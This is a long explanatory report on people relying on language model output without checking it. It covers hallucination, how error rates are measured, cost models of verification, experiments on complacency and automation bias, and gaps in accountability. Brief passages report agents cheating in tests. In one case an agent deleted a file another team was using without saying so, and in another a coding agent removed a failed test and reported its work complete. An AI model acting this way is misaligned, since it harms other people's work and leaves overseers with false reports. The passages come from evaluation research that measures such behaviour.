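# Unchecked reliance on language model output, and hidden causes when it fails

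## What unchecked reliance is, and how a failure can go unanswered for

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a computer system, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code or actions in reply to a request. People use models to summarise documents, draft letters, write software and find rules they would once have looked up themselves. Some of the output is wrong. Unchecked reliance means acting on the output without first comparing it with an independent source or with one's own work. When harm follows, the organisation that used the model may not know that the model was the cause, or it may know and give a different reason or none.

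### How a model produces text

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. Given the words so far, it assigns a likelihood to each possible next word. To answer a request, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Many products first search the web for relevant documents and attach them to the request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model better material, but it still generates the answer word by word. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a model can attribute an invented answer to a real source, or invent the source too.

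A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read like everything else the model writes. People who are out of their depth often hesitate or get the jargon slightly wrong, but a model's wrong answer usually has the right jargon, a tidy structure and perhaps a few citations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that users come to mistake this polish for reliability. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein called the systems "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

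Part of the problem is how developers score their models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, from September 2025, points out that most scoreboards rank models by the share of questions they get right. Under that rule, a guess sometimes earns a point but "I don't know" never does, so a model that guesses ranks above a more careful one. Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer 52% of the time, while its older o4-mini declined 1% of the time.

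Many errors in model output involve no invention. A model may give last year's figure or leave out the exception that determines the answer. These errors are probably harder to catch than a made-up court case, because a quick search will often turn up an old page that matches the output.

### Overreliance, and who is involved

Overreliance is accepting or acting on model output that is wrong, or relying on a model more than its reliability warrants. It is a behavior, while trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A clerk with a low opinion of a model may still paste in its answer to finish work on time. People who overrely on a model usually don't intend to hand over responsibility.

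The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting correct output or refusing to use a system that would have helped. A doctor who dismisses a model's correct warning also makes a mistake, and it can harm the patient. Telling users to trust models less is therefore poor general advice. Users need a way to tell which answers to accept, and the wording of an answer gives them little help. They may also need to accept only part of a reply, because nine sentences of a summary may be right and the tenth wrong.

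Four parties matter when something goes wrong. The user makes the request and reads the reply. The operator, called the "deployer" in EU law, is the organisation that uses the model in its work or service, and it often employs the user. The provider develops the model or AI product and supplies it to others. There may be several providers in a row, and the EU's AI Act also recognises "downstream" providers, which build another company's model into their own products.

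The affected person is whoever bears the consequences, such as the tenant who gets the letter or the patient whose notes contain the mistake. Sometimes this is also the user, but often it is someone who never saw the model's output, never agreed to its use and has no reason to suspect that a model was involved. Unlike a user, who can ask again if they doubt an answer, such a person sees only a decision with the operator's name on it.

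### How reliable models are in late 2026

The best models answer about four in five difficult factual questions correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers law, health, business, software and other fields. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of answers correct. The test also gives a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and the remaining 9% or so were partial answers or refusals. So when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

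Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does far better on that last point, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including declined questions, so it does not mean that 4% of the model's answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and be useless. Artificial Analysis also made the test hard by removing questions that most models had already mastered, so a 12% error rate on it is weak evidence of how often a model gets routine office queries wrong.

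*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question to pass, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%. Nearly three quarters of all the wrong answers involved visual perception. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, picked starting questions that at least one current model had failed at least once, so the test overstates how often models fail at simple things in general. Still, the drop matters to anyone who stops checking a model after a few satisfactory tries.

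*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in October 2026, tested leading chatbots on the kind of question that members of the public ask. Full Fact put the same questions to the chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate. The recurring faults were outdated information presented as current, and rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they held in all four. In August, Full Fact (2026) had reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases after it had published its own fact checks.

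Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, can also go wrong by cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the ranking, cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The estimates are rough (for Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of the models with the lowest rates means little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be noise.

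In one of the test cases, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The person who set the task would have seen more free space and no sign of a problem.

Something similar happens in real work, though less often than the worst test scores might suggest. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one case, an agent removed a software test that it had failed to convert, then listed the conversion as complete. A user who reads only the closing summary will miss this kind of error, because the summary itself misreports the work.

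### Why there is no single error rate

No single number describes how often models are wrong. The error rates above range from under 1% to over 60% because they measure different things. Some of the gap comes from differences between models and some from differences between tasks.

Reported error rates depend a good deal on what the testers count. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (October 2025) described a study in which journalists at 22 public service media organizations graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers but a factual inaccuracy in only 20%. Bad sourcing was the most common fault. The models tested are now old, but the choice of what to count still matters, because someone could have quoted either figure as "the error rate".

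An error rate can also differ widely depending on whether it counts individual claims or whole responses. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.2 model in December 2025, it reported both the share of claims that contained a factual error and the share of responses that contained at least one major error. Suppose each claim in a report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The provider can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but a report with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ chance, or about 18%, of containing at least one error.

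Operators therefore learn little from a published score. They need to know how often the model is wrong on their own tasks and documents, judged by a standard that fits how they use the answers. They can only find this out by checking a sample of the model's output.

### From a wrong output to someone who answers for it

In this report, accountability means that someone has a duty to explain what happened and someone else has the power to impose consequences if the explanation is not good enough. That second party might be a court, a regulator, a customer who can leave or a manager who can dismiss staff. Both parts are necessary. A company that publishes a frank account of its mistake to people who can do nothing about it faces no consequences from them. If a company pays a refund but refuses to discuss the matter, nobody learns why the harm occurred. An accountability gap exists when harm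 has occurred and nobody can be made to explain it, correct it or bear the consequences.

Several steps come between a model's mistake and anyone answering for it. The model produces a wrong output, a person accepts it without checking, and harm follows. Someone then has to establish that the output contributed to the failure, a step called attribution. Finally, the operator decides whether to tell anyone outside.

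The first two links determine how many errors get through, and improving one can weaken the other, so a better model does not guarantee fewer failures. In a hypothetical case, a model gives 10,000 answers and 5% are wrong. Staff check 70% of the answers and catch every error they check, which leaves 150 wrong answers in use. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, but the staff are reassured and check just 10%, the number rises to 180.

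The later links determine whether anyone answers for the errors that get through. In a hypothetical case, a town council pays a supplement to people who look after a disabled relative. A benefits officer asks a model for the eligibility rules. The reply is clear and mostly right, but it gives a savings limit of £6,000, and the limit went up to £10,000 last year. The officer copies the figure into a standard letter, and over the next four months the council wrongly refuses 140 people.

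The chain may break at the first step, because nobody asks about harm they haven't noticed. Each of the 140 reads an official letter, concludes that the rules exclude them and gives up.

Or one of them appeals and wins, and the council finds the wrong figure in its template. By then the officer has changed jobs and the conversation with the model is gone. The council has no audit trail (a stored record of what someone asked the model, what it answered, who accepted the answer and what they checked). In good faith, the manager writes "clerical error" in the file and reminds the team to take care. Attribution has failed, and the remaining staff go on asking the model about other benefits.

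In a third version, the officer still works there and remembers using the chatbot. The manager now knows the cause, pays the arrears and sends 140 apologies for "an administrative error". The council has answered for the money, but no councillor or auditor will ask why staff were relying on a chatbot for the law, and the provider has no complaint to investigate. A neighbouring council that uses the same product in the same way will get no warning.

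The manager withheld disclosure of failure, which means saying, after something has gone wrong, that model output contributed to it. Disclosure of use means saying in advance that a model helped to produce a piece of work. If the original letter had included such a disclosure, the applicants would have had a reason to question the figure, and whoever handled the appeal would have known where to start looking.

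Broken chains also distort estimates of how large the problem is. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to sort 1,339 entries in a public collection, the AI Incident Database, by whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification or oversight. Reports of such reliance increased between 2015 and 2025 as the technology spread. But an event can enter a collection like this only if someone noticed the harm, connected it with an AI system and made it public, so none of the three versions of the council's story would be in it.

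## Why people stop checking

People can often prevent harm from a language model's wrong answer by checking it before they act on it, but checking takes time, and they have other work to do. A simple comparison of that time with the expected benefit of checking explains much of their behavior, including why they may let more errors through after their employer buys a better model.

### The arithmetic of a check

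Take a worker who weighs only their own costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss the worker would bear if the error got through, and c the cost of the check. On average a check saves the worker p × d × L, so it is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $10 of the worker's time and finds 80% of errors, and each error found averts a loss of $500. Checking is then worthwhile when p, the probability that an output is wrong, is above 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the worker checks, and 1% of outputs pass with an error. If the employer then switches to a model that is wrong only 2% of the time, a check saves $8 on average but still costs $10. The worker stops checking, and 2% of outputs pass with an error, twice as many as with the less accurate model.

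The worker's choice is reasonable. Before the switch, each output cost them $15 on average ($10 for the check and $5 for the errors it missed). Now each one costs them $10. But suppose each error also costs other people $20,000. Counting only those costs, a $10 check is worthwhile down to an error rate of 10 / (0.8 × 20,000), or 0.0625% (one output in 1,600). Between that rate and 2.5%, skipping the check saves the worker money but costs other people more, on average, than the check would have cost.

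In this example, switching to the better model lets more errors through only if its error rate is between 1% and 2.5%. At 3%, the worker would still check, and errors would get through in only 0.6% of outputs. Below 1%, even unchecked, the new model would let through fewer errors than the old one did with checking.

The formula assumes that the worker knows p, but most people have only an impression of how often a model is wrong. It allows for only one kind of check, although people can also skim, spot-check or redo the work. It leaves out tiredness, habit and what colleagues do, and it assumes that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

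### Do people respond to costs and error rates?

In experiments, people do respond to the effort of checking and the stakes of a mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the AI's explanation made its answer much easier to verify, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. In an easy maze, where the explanation saved them little work, it made no difference. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for accuracy. Both c and L therefore matter, at least in a maze, where an answer is easier to verify than in most office tasks because anyone can trace the path to see whether it reaches the exit.

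The closest test of what happens when p falls comes from recruitment. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters were hired to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. They judged each candidate's mathematical ability, and their judgments were compared with test scores from an OECD dataset. Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters recommendations from a perfect AI, a good one or a weaker one, or no recommendations, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the good AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the weaker one. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to follow the recommendation. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who had the most to add.

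Dell'Acqua's mathematical model has much the same logic as the worked example. A recruiter can make an effort at cost C and be sure of the right decision, or follow the AI's signal without effort. They make the effort only when the signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C, that is, when they are still in real doubt. They do all the work themselves if the AI is useless and none if it is perfect. With an AI in between, they sometimes skip the work when the signal is wrong, so accuracy dips. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they try, but Dell'Acqua notes that the basic tension remains under a more realistic assumption.

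This system recommended candidates and was not a language model, and the recruiters knew how good it was. People at work usually have to guess how good their AI is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this difficulty with 400 users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn whether the answer was right only if they verify it, and unchecked use gives them a noisier and more favorable impression of the AI. Someone who stops checking therefore stops collecting the evidence that might persuade them to start again.

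Colleagues can make this worse. Biswas let the simulated users see others accepting answers unchecked, and made that choice more attractive as it became more common. Overreliance, measured as unchecked use weighted by how wrong the answer was, rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Letting users learn from one another's results, without this pressure to conform, left average overreliance almost unchanged. Making other people's checks visible reversed the increase. The simulation contains no data from real offices, so it shows only that imitation could be enough to make a whole team careless, but it suggests that a manager who wants people to check should let them see others doing it.

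### Why checking is hard even for experts

The worked example assumed an easy check that usually succeeds, but some people use language models even though they do not trust them. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, all PhD students or postdocs, use chatbots on tasks from their own work. The participants thought aloud for half an hour, and the observers did not tell them in advance that the study was about checking. Nine said outright that they did not trust language models, and used them anyway because they were useful.

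One participant, working in a new field, asked the chatbot three times for sources. It returned invented references in a convincing academic format and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Others followed links to missing or unrelated pages. Some searched a paper for a claim the chatbot had attributed to it, found nothing because the chatbot had reworded the claim, and had to read the paper to find out whether the claim was there.

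Participants also had to do a lot of work to rule out sources that were real but irrelevant. The chatbots often began by paraphrasing the question, which made the rest of the answer look on topic. They then listed papers that had promising titles but did not support the point. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance". Some participants assumed the mistake was theirs and reread their questions.

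Problems like these both raise c and lower d. If the check in the worked example took twice as long and found half as many errors, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to 10%, and the worker would not check even the older model's output.

Knowing the subject helped, mostly because people could tell when to be suspicious. Participants often checked after noticing a clash with something they already knew. Newcomers to a topic had fewer such clues and often did not check at all, though a few were more careful because they felt unsure of the subject. This is a problem because people tend to ask a model about the things they know least about.

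Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. That can be sensible, because people never use much of what they look up. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that that moment "may never come", and if it does, the person may have forgotten which facts they never verified. Another participant checked one quotation, found it in the source and accepted the next two without checking them.

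The study can't provide an estimate of d. It had only 16 participants, many of whom used GPT-4o, now an old model, and it did not count the errors they missed. People thinking aloud can also report only the decisions they notice themselves making, so an observer has nothing to record when someone reads a plausible sentence and moves on.

### Nobody asks whether you checked

The worker's loss, L, depends on how likely anyone is to trace the error back to them. In the worked example, the $500 could stand for a 10% chance of a $5,000 setback to the worker's career. If that chance fell to 5%, L would fall to $250 and the threshold would double to 5%. Staff therefore have less reason to prevent errors when their organisation cannot tell where errors come from.

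Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 participants on what they call AI complacency, which means an employee deliberately failing to check AI output even when it contains errors. In the first experiment, participants played staff at a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two posts contradicted the brief. One gave the opening hours as 24/7, and the other offered free shipping on every order. Le and Kunz told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check would do and that no manager would review the posts.

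In all six experiments, participants who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent. For each point lower on the accountability scale, complacency scores were 0.14 to 0.32 points higher. In the first experiment, each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of approving one false post by about 1.75 and the other by about 1.6, but made no clear difference to the odds of approving the two accurate posts.

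A lack of accountability for monitoring probably contributes to complacency, but Le and Kunz's experiments don't establish their conclusion that it is the primary driver. Their statistical models leave at least 84% of the variation in complacency unexplained. The models also use participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt, and a conscientious person may feel accountable whatever the instructions are. In the first experiment, the average rating was 5.63 under one set of instructions and only 6.07 under the other.

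The later experiments are more useful to a manager because they suggest where the problem is worst. When participants handled a refund request, low accountability had a clear effect on complacency only if the procedure was complicated and they had other urgent work. In a clinic scenario, complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output if they thought of the job as part of a team effort, but not if they worked alone. In a warranty scenario, complacency made participants more inclined to trust wrong output when the company judged them on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results.

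Based on these findings, Le and Kunz recommend making named individuals responsible for checking, cutting unnecessary steps so that people have attention to spare, and judging staff by outcomes. The finding about procedure should concern operators who respond to AI errors by adding checklists. However, most participants were online recruits playing a role, and none stood to lose a customer or a job. One experiment used 160 retail workers, but they also judged an invented report. Le and Kunz did not test their remedies in a workplace.

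### Automation bias

People sometimes skip checks without deciding to. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even evidence in plain sight. It can lead to errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In the early 1990s, psychologists studying how people monitor automated aircraft systems found that attention suffers when someone has to watch a system that is usually right while also doing something else.

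Vasconcelos and colleagues object to treating overreliance as an unavoidable flaw in human thinking, since their participants were more careful when care paid better. The two accounts are compatible, because a person may reasonably decide that a system is good enough and then stop reconsidering. In that case, a reward for accuracy will do little during a busy afternoon unless something also prompts the person to look again. This matters when an operator is choosing between paying for accuracy and redesigning the job.

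### What workers say they do

The largest survey on the subject, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), suggests that unchecked use is common. Of employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely, 42% at least sometimes). 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 72% said they had put in less effort because they could rely on it. The workplace sample covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries (Lockey and Gillespie, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, 2025).

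The 66% is a share of people, not of outputs. It includes someone who skipped a single check in a year, so it can't say how much unchecked material is in circulation. It also rests on what people were willing to admit. Fieldwork began in November 2024 and ended the following January, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so the answers describe habits formed with much weaker models. The cost model predicts less checking now that models are better, but the survey can't test that. (The researchers receive funding through a partnership with KPMG.)

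The survey's results fit the idea that people check less when they expect fewer errors. Of the factors the researchers compared, AI literacy was the strongest predictor of critical engagement with AI, and trust in AI at work was the only one associated with less of it. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to say that they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The second gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Training may teach people how to check AI output but also make them confident enough to skip checking.

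Many workers also hide their use of AI. Lockey and Gillespie report that 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. This weakens later checks, because a manager who thinks a trusted colleague wrote a report will probably not look up whether its sources exist.

When someone skips a check, a colleague often has to deal with the consequences. Lockey and Gillespie cite a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of US workers said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked good but lacked substance. Each case took the recipient almost two hours to resolve. The sender saves the few minutes a check would have taken and may never learn how much time the recipient lost.

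### Is it rational to skip the check?

One objection to checking everything is that it wastes time when a model is nearly always right, and may even make things worse. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid participants to classify statements as true or false, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was confident, participants were less accurate than if they had simply copied its answer. They also put in less effort, as Dell'Acqua would predict, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Their accuracy suffered more because they trusted their own judgement too much, which is the reverse of automation bias.

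The best policy in the experiment, which used GPT-4o, was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of human and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

This exposes a real gap in the cost model. Let f be the chance that a check turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a wrong correction costs as much as any other error, checking pays only when

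[p × d − (1 − p) × f] × L > c

If 2% of a model's outputs are wrong and a checker fixes 80% of those, wrongly changing just 2% of the correct outputs is enough to add more errors than the checker removes. Checking would then be harmful even if it took no time or money. Checkers therefore need something more reliable than a hunch to check against, such as the statute or the original invoice.

The objection holds for tasks like this one, but it doesn't justify most of the skipped checks that workers report. The AI in the experiment gave a probability, and Agarwal and colleagues' method requires those probabilities to be calibrated, so that statements rated 90% likely to be true are true about 90% of the time. A chatbot's paragraph usually comes without probabilities, so the reader can't tell which sentences don't need checking. The experiment also counted every mistake equally, but a wrong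 figure at work may do no harm or may cause someone to lose their home. In the worked example, skipping a $10 check at a 2% error rate costs other people $320 on average.

An operator that decides to automate routine cases can measure the error rate, keep testing a sample and send high-stakes cases to a person. If a worker instead stops reading the routine cases without telling anyone, the operator has no reason to take these precautions, because it still believes a person is reviewing every case.

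## How often people accept wrong answers, and what makes them check

Some researchers measure how many wrong answers people accept by deciding in advance whether the model will be right, then recording what people do with its answer. Surveys can't measure this, because people who accept an error usually don't know it.

### Puzzles with a planted answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person answering one question. Each person tried seven puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

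Participants with access to AI could choose to open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o on any puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification either way.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8% right. Those with AI access got 71.0% right when the AI was correct, about 25 points above the unaided score, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, about 14 points below (the paper's abstract gives 15). The AI was wrong in about half the trials, but people with access still averaged about 51%, slightly above the unaided score, because people did poorly on these puzzles on their own.

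AI access also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77.0% with access and 65.3% without it. Among participants with access, confidence was not clearly lower for those who had faced more wrong answers.

### What the 73% and the 80% measure

Accounts of Shaw and Nave's paper give the rate at which people accepted wrong answers as either 73% or 80%, and both figures are in the paper. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. They followed right answers 92.7% of the time, so they did not distinguish well between the two. The 73.2% figure pools all the experiments, including the conditions in which Shaw and Nave rushed participants or paid them for accuracy. In the other pooled cases, people rejected the wrong answer, and they then either solved the puzzle (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

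Both figures count only the trials on which someone consulted the AI. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 52.8% of the trials where it was set to be wrong and accepted its answer on 79.8% of those, so they accepted about 42% of the wrong answers available to them (0.528 × 0.798).

The 80% also overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the planted answer alone. If the AI made no difference when the chat stayed closed, the whole 14-point drop in accuracy came from the 52.8% of trials on which participants opened it. The drop on those trials was then about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). On that assumption, the AI caused the error in roughly a third of the cases in which people accepted its wrong answer. In the rest, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

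### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This lowered accuracy with and without AI, but people under time pressure who opened the chat followed wrong answers about as often as those with no time limit (72.3% against 74.6%). In the pooled analysis, however, time pressure made following a wrong answer more likely relative to successfully correcting it.

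In the third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among participants who opened the chat, this group rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, while the group without pay or feedback rejected 20.0%. The group with pay and feedback also accepted more of the AI's right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI.

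The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. The feedback may have mattered more, because it let people quickly learn that the assistant was often wrong, and office workers rarely get such feedback.

Even with pay and feedback, people accepted 58% of the wrong answers they saw. Their accuracy was 64.2% on the one puzzle they had to solve without AI and averaged 63.3% on the puzzles where they could use it. An assistant that was wrong half the time no longer gave any net benefit to people who were trying harder.

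### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

At work, people can often leave a question open until they have looked it up, but AI may make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose a model that got almost all of these questions wrong.

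In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". Under those rules, guessing gains money on average only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI still answered 98% of the questions and got about 17% right, so they lost about 6 cents per question. When the researchers repeated the rules before every question, people with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

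The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, participants with no money at stake declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw no advice. This is worrying for operators that build AI suggestions into their software, because staff who admit that they don't know something have a reason to find out.

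### Errors in everyday tasks

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine and others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI users took about half as long overall. On the first four pairs, the groups were about equally accurate (92% with search and 95% with AI). For one car in the fifth pair, the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of the search group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group.

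The 47% figure overstates how alert the AI users were. Of the 51 AI users, 24 chose correctly, and all of them had received accurate information, in some cases because they had put the question in their own words. The other 27 received inaccurate information and all chose the wrong car. Nobody refined their question after seeing a wrong answer. In a survey afterwards, the AI users rated the reliability of their results as highly as the search users did.

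*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how people behave while they accept a chatbot's errors. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to complete a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how far it influenced participants' final answers.

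People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to skip the task instructions at the start, paste in whole sections and edit them little. Those who relied less on it read the task carefully and often changed text after pasting it. Some people doubted a false claim, asked the chatbot follow-up questions and then accepted it anyway. They may have felt they had checked the claim, but a second answer from the same model is not an independent source.

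The researchers set time limits that made the AI necessary and told participants to use it, so the study is better evidence of what overreliance looks like than of how common it is. An operator could look for the same signs in its own software logs, but the search would also flag some sensible behavior, such as pasting a whole paragraph that is right.

### When the AI is an "employee"

Some companies now describe their AI systems as members of staff. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how carefully managers check the systems' work. They gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. The documents were identical, but some managers read that they came from an AI tool, some from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 and some from a human employee named Alex.

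Across the 813 managers in the analysis, labelling the AI an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, who made up 23% of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey. In that group, the "AI employee" label lowered the review score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, from 0.44 to about 0.37 on a scale of 0 to 1, a drop of 16%. Those managers also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

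The managers were also 22 points more likely to ask for an additional review, even though the researchers penalised unnecessary requests. The extra review could repair some of the damage if the next reviewer reads carefully. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, however, Wiles described the managers as "just kind of kicking it down the road".

The result is fragile. If the same 23% applied to the final sample, the subgroup contained about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. Companies also choose whether to put AI on their charts, so managers at those that do may differ in other ways. Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not produce the same pattern.

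Three of the four authors work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells companies advice on adopting AI and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need to redesign how their staff work with it. BCG's short website summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), reported that managers found 18% fewer errors but left out that the label made no detectable difference for most managers in the experiment. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) omitted this too. Readers of either account would expect the label to make managers careless in any company.

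The low scores under every label may matter more to operators. Managers who thought the drafts came from an AI tool averaged 0.48, even though reviewing was their only task. They were short of time, as many managers are at work. A manager's signature on a document is therefore weak evidence that someone has found its errors.

### Highlighting, hedging and warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that people use through an organisation, such as an airline's service assistant or an employer's help tool. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies it compares examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when a remedy for unchecked reliance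 doesn't work, researchers often can't tell whether people never became suspicious or tried to check and failed. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of such chatbots in real settings, and little is known about whether an organisation's branding makes users less careful.

Highlighting doubtful passages has one of the largest measured effects. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people choose between pairs of SUVs with a tool built on GPT-3. For some participants, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the pair where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53% with the red highlighting. When the tool also marked high-confidence measurements in green, 58% chose correctly. Accuracy on the easier pairs was similar in all three groups.

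The colour highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who had highlighting and began with a full comparison question, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up on the second pair, where the model was mostly right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third pair, where it was often wrong.

But the experiment was unusually favorable to highlighting. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first question about the third pair, so asking again was likely to produce the right answer. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake. Even under these favorable conditions, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

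Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people worked on logic and estimation problems with highlighting, a permanent disclaimer, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the methods generally did not help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Highlighting probably works best when it points to a fact the reader can look up, which is seldom possible with a logic problem.

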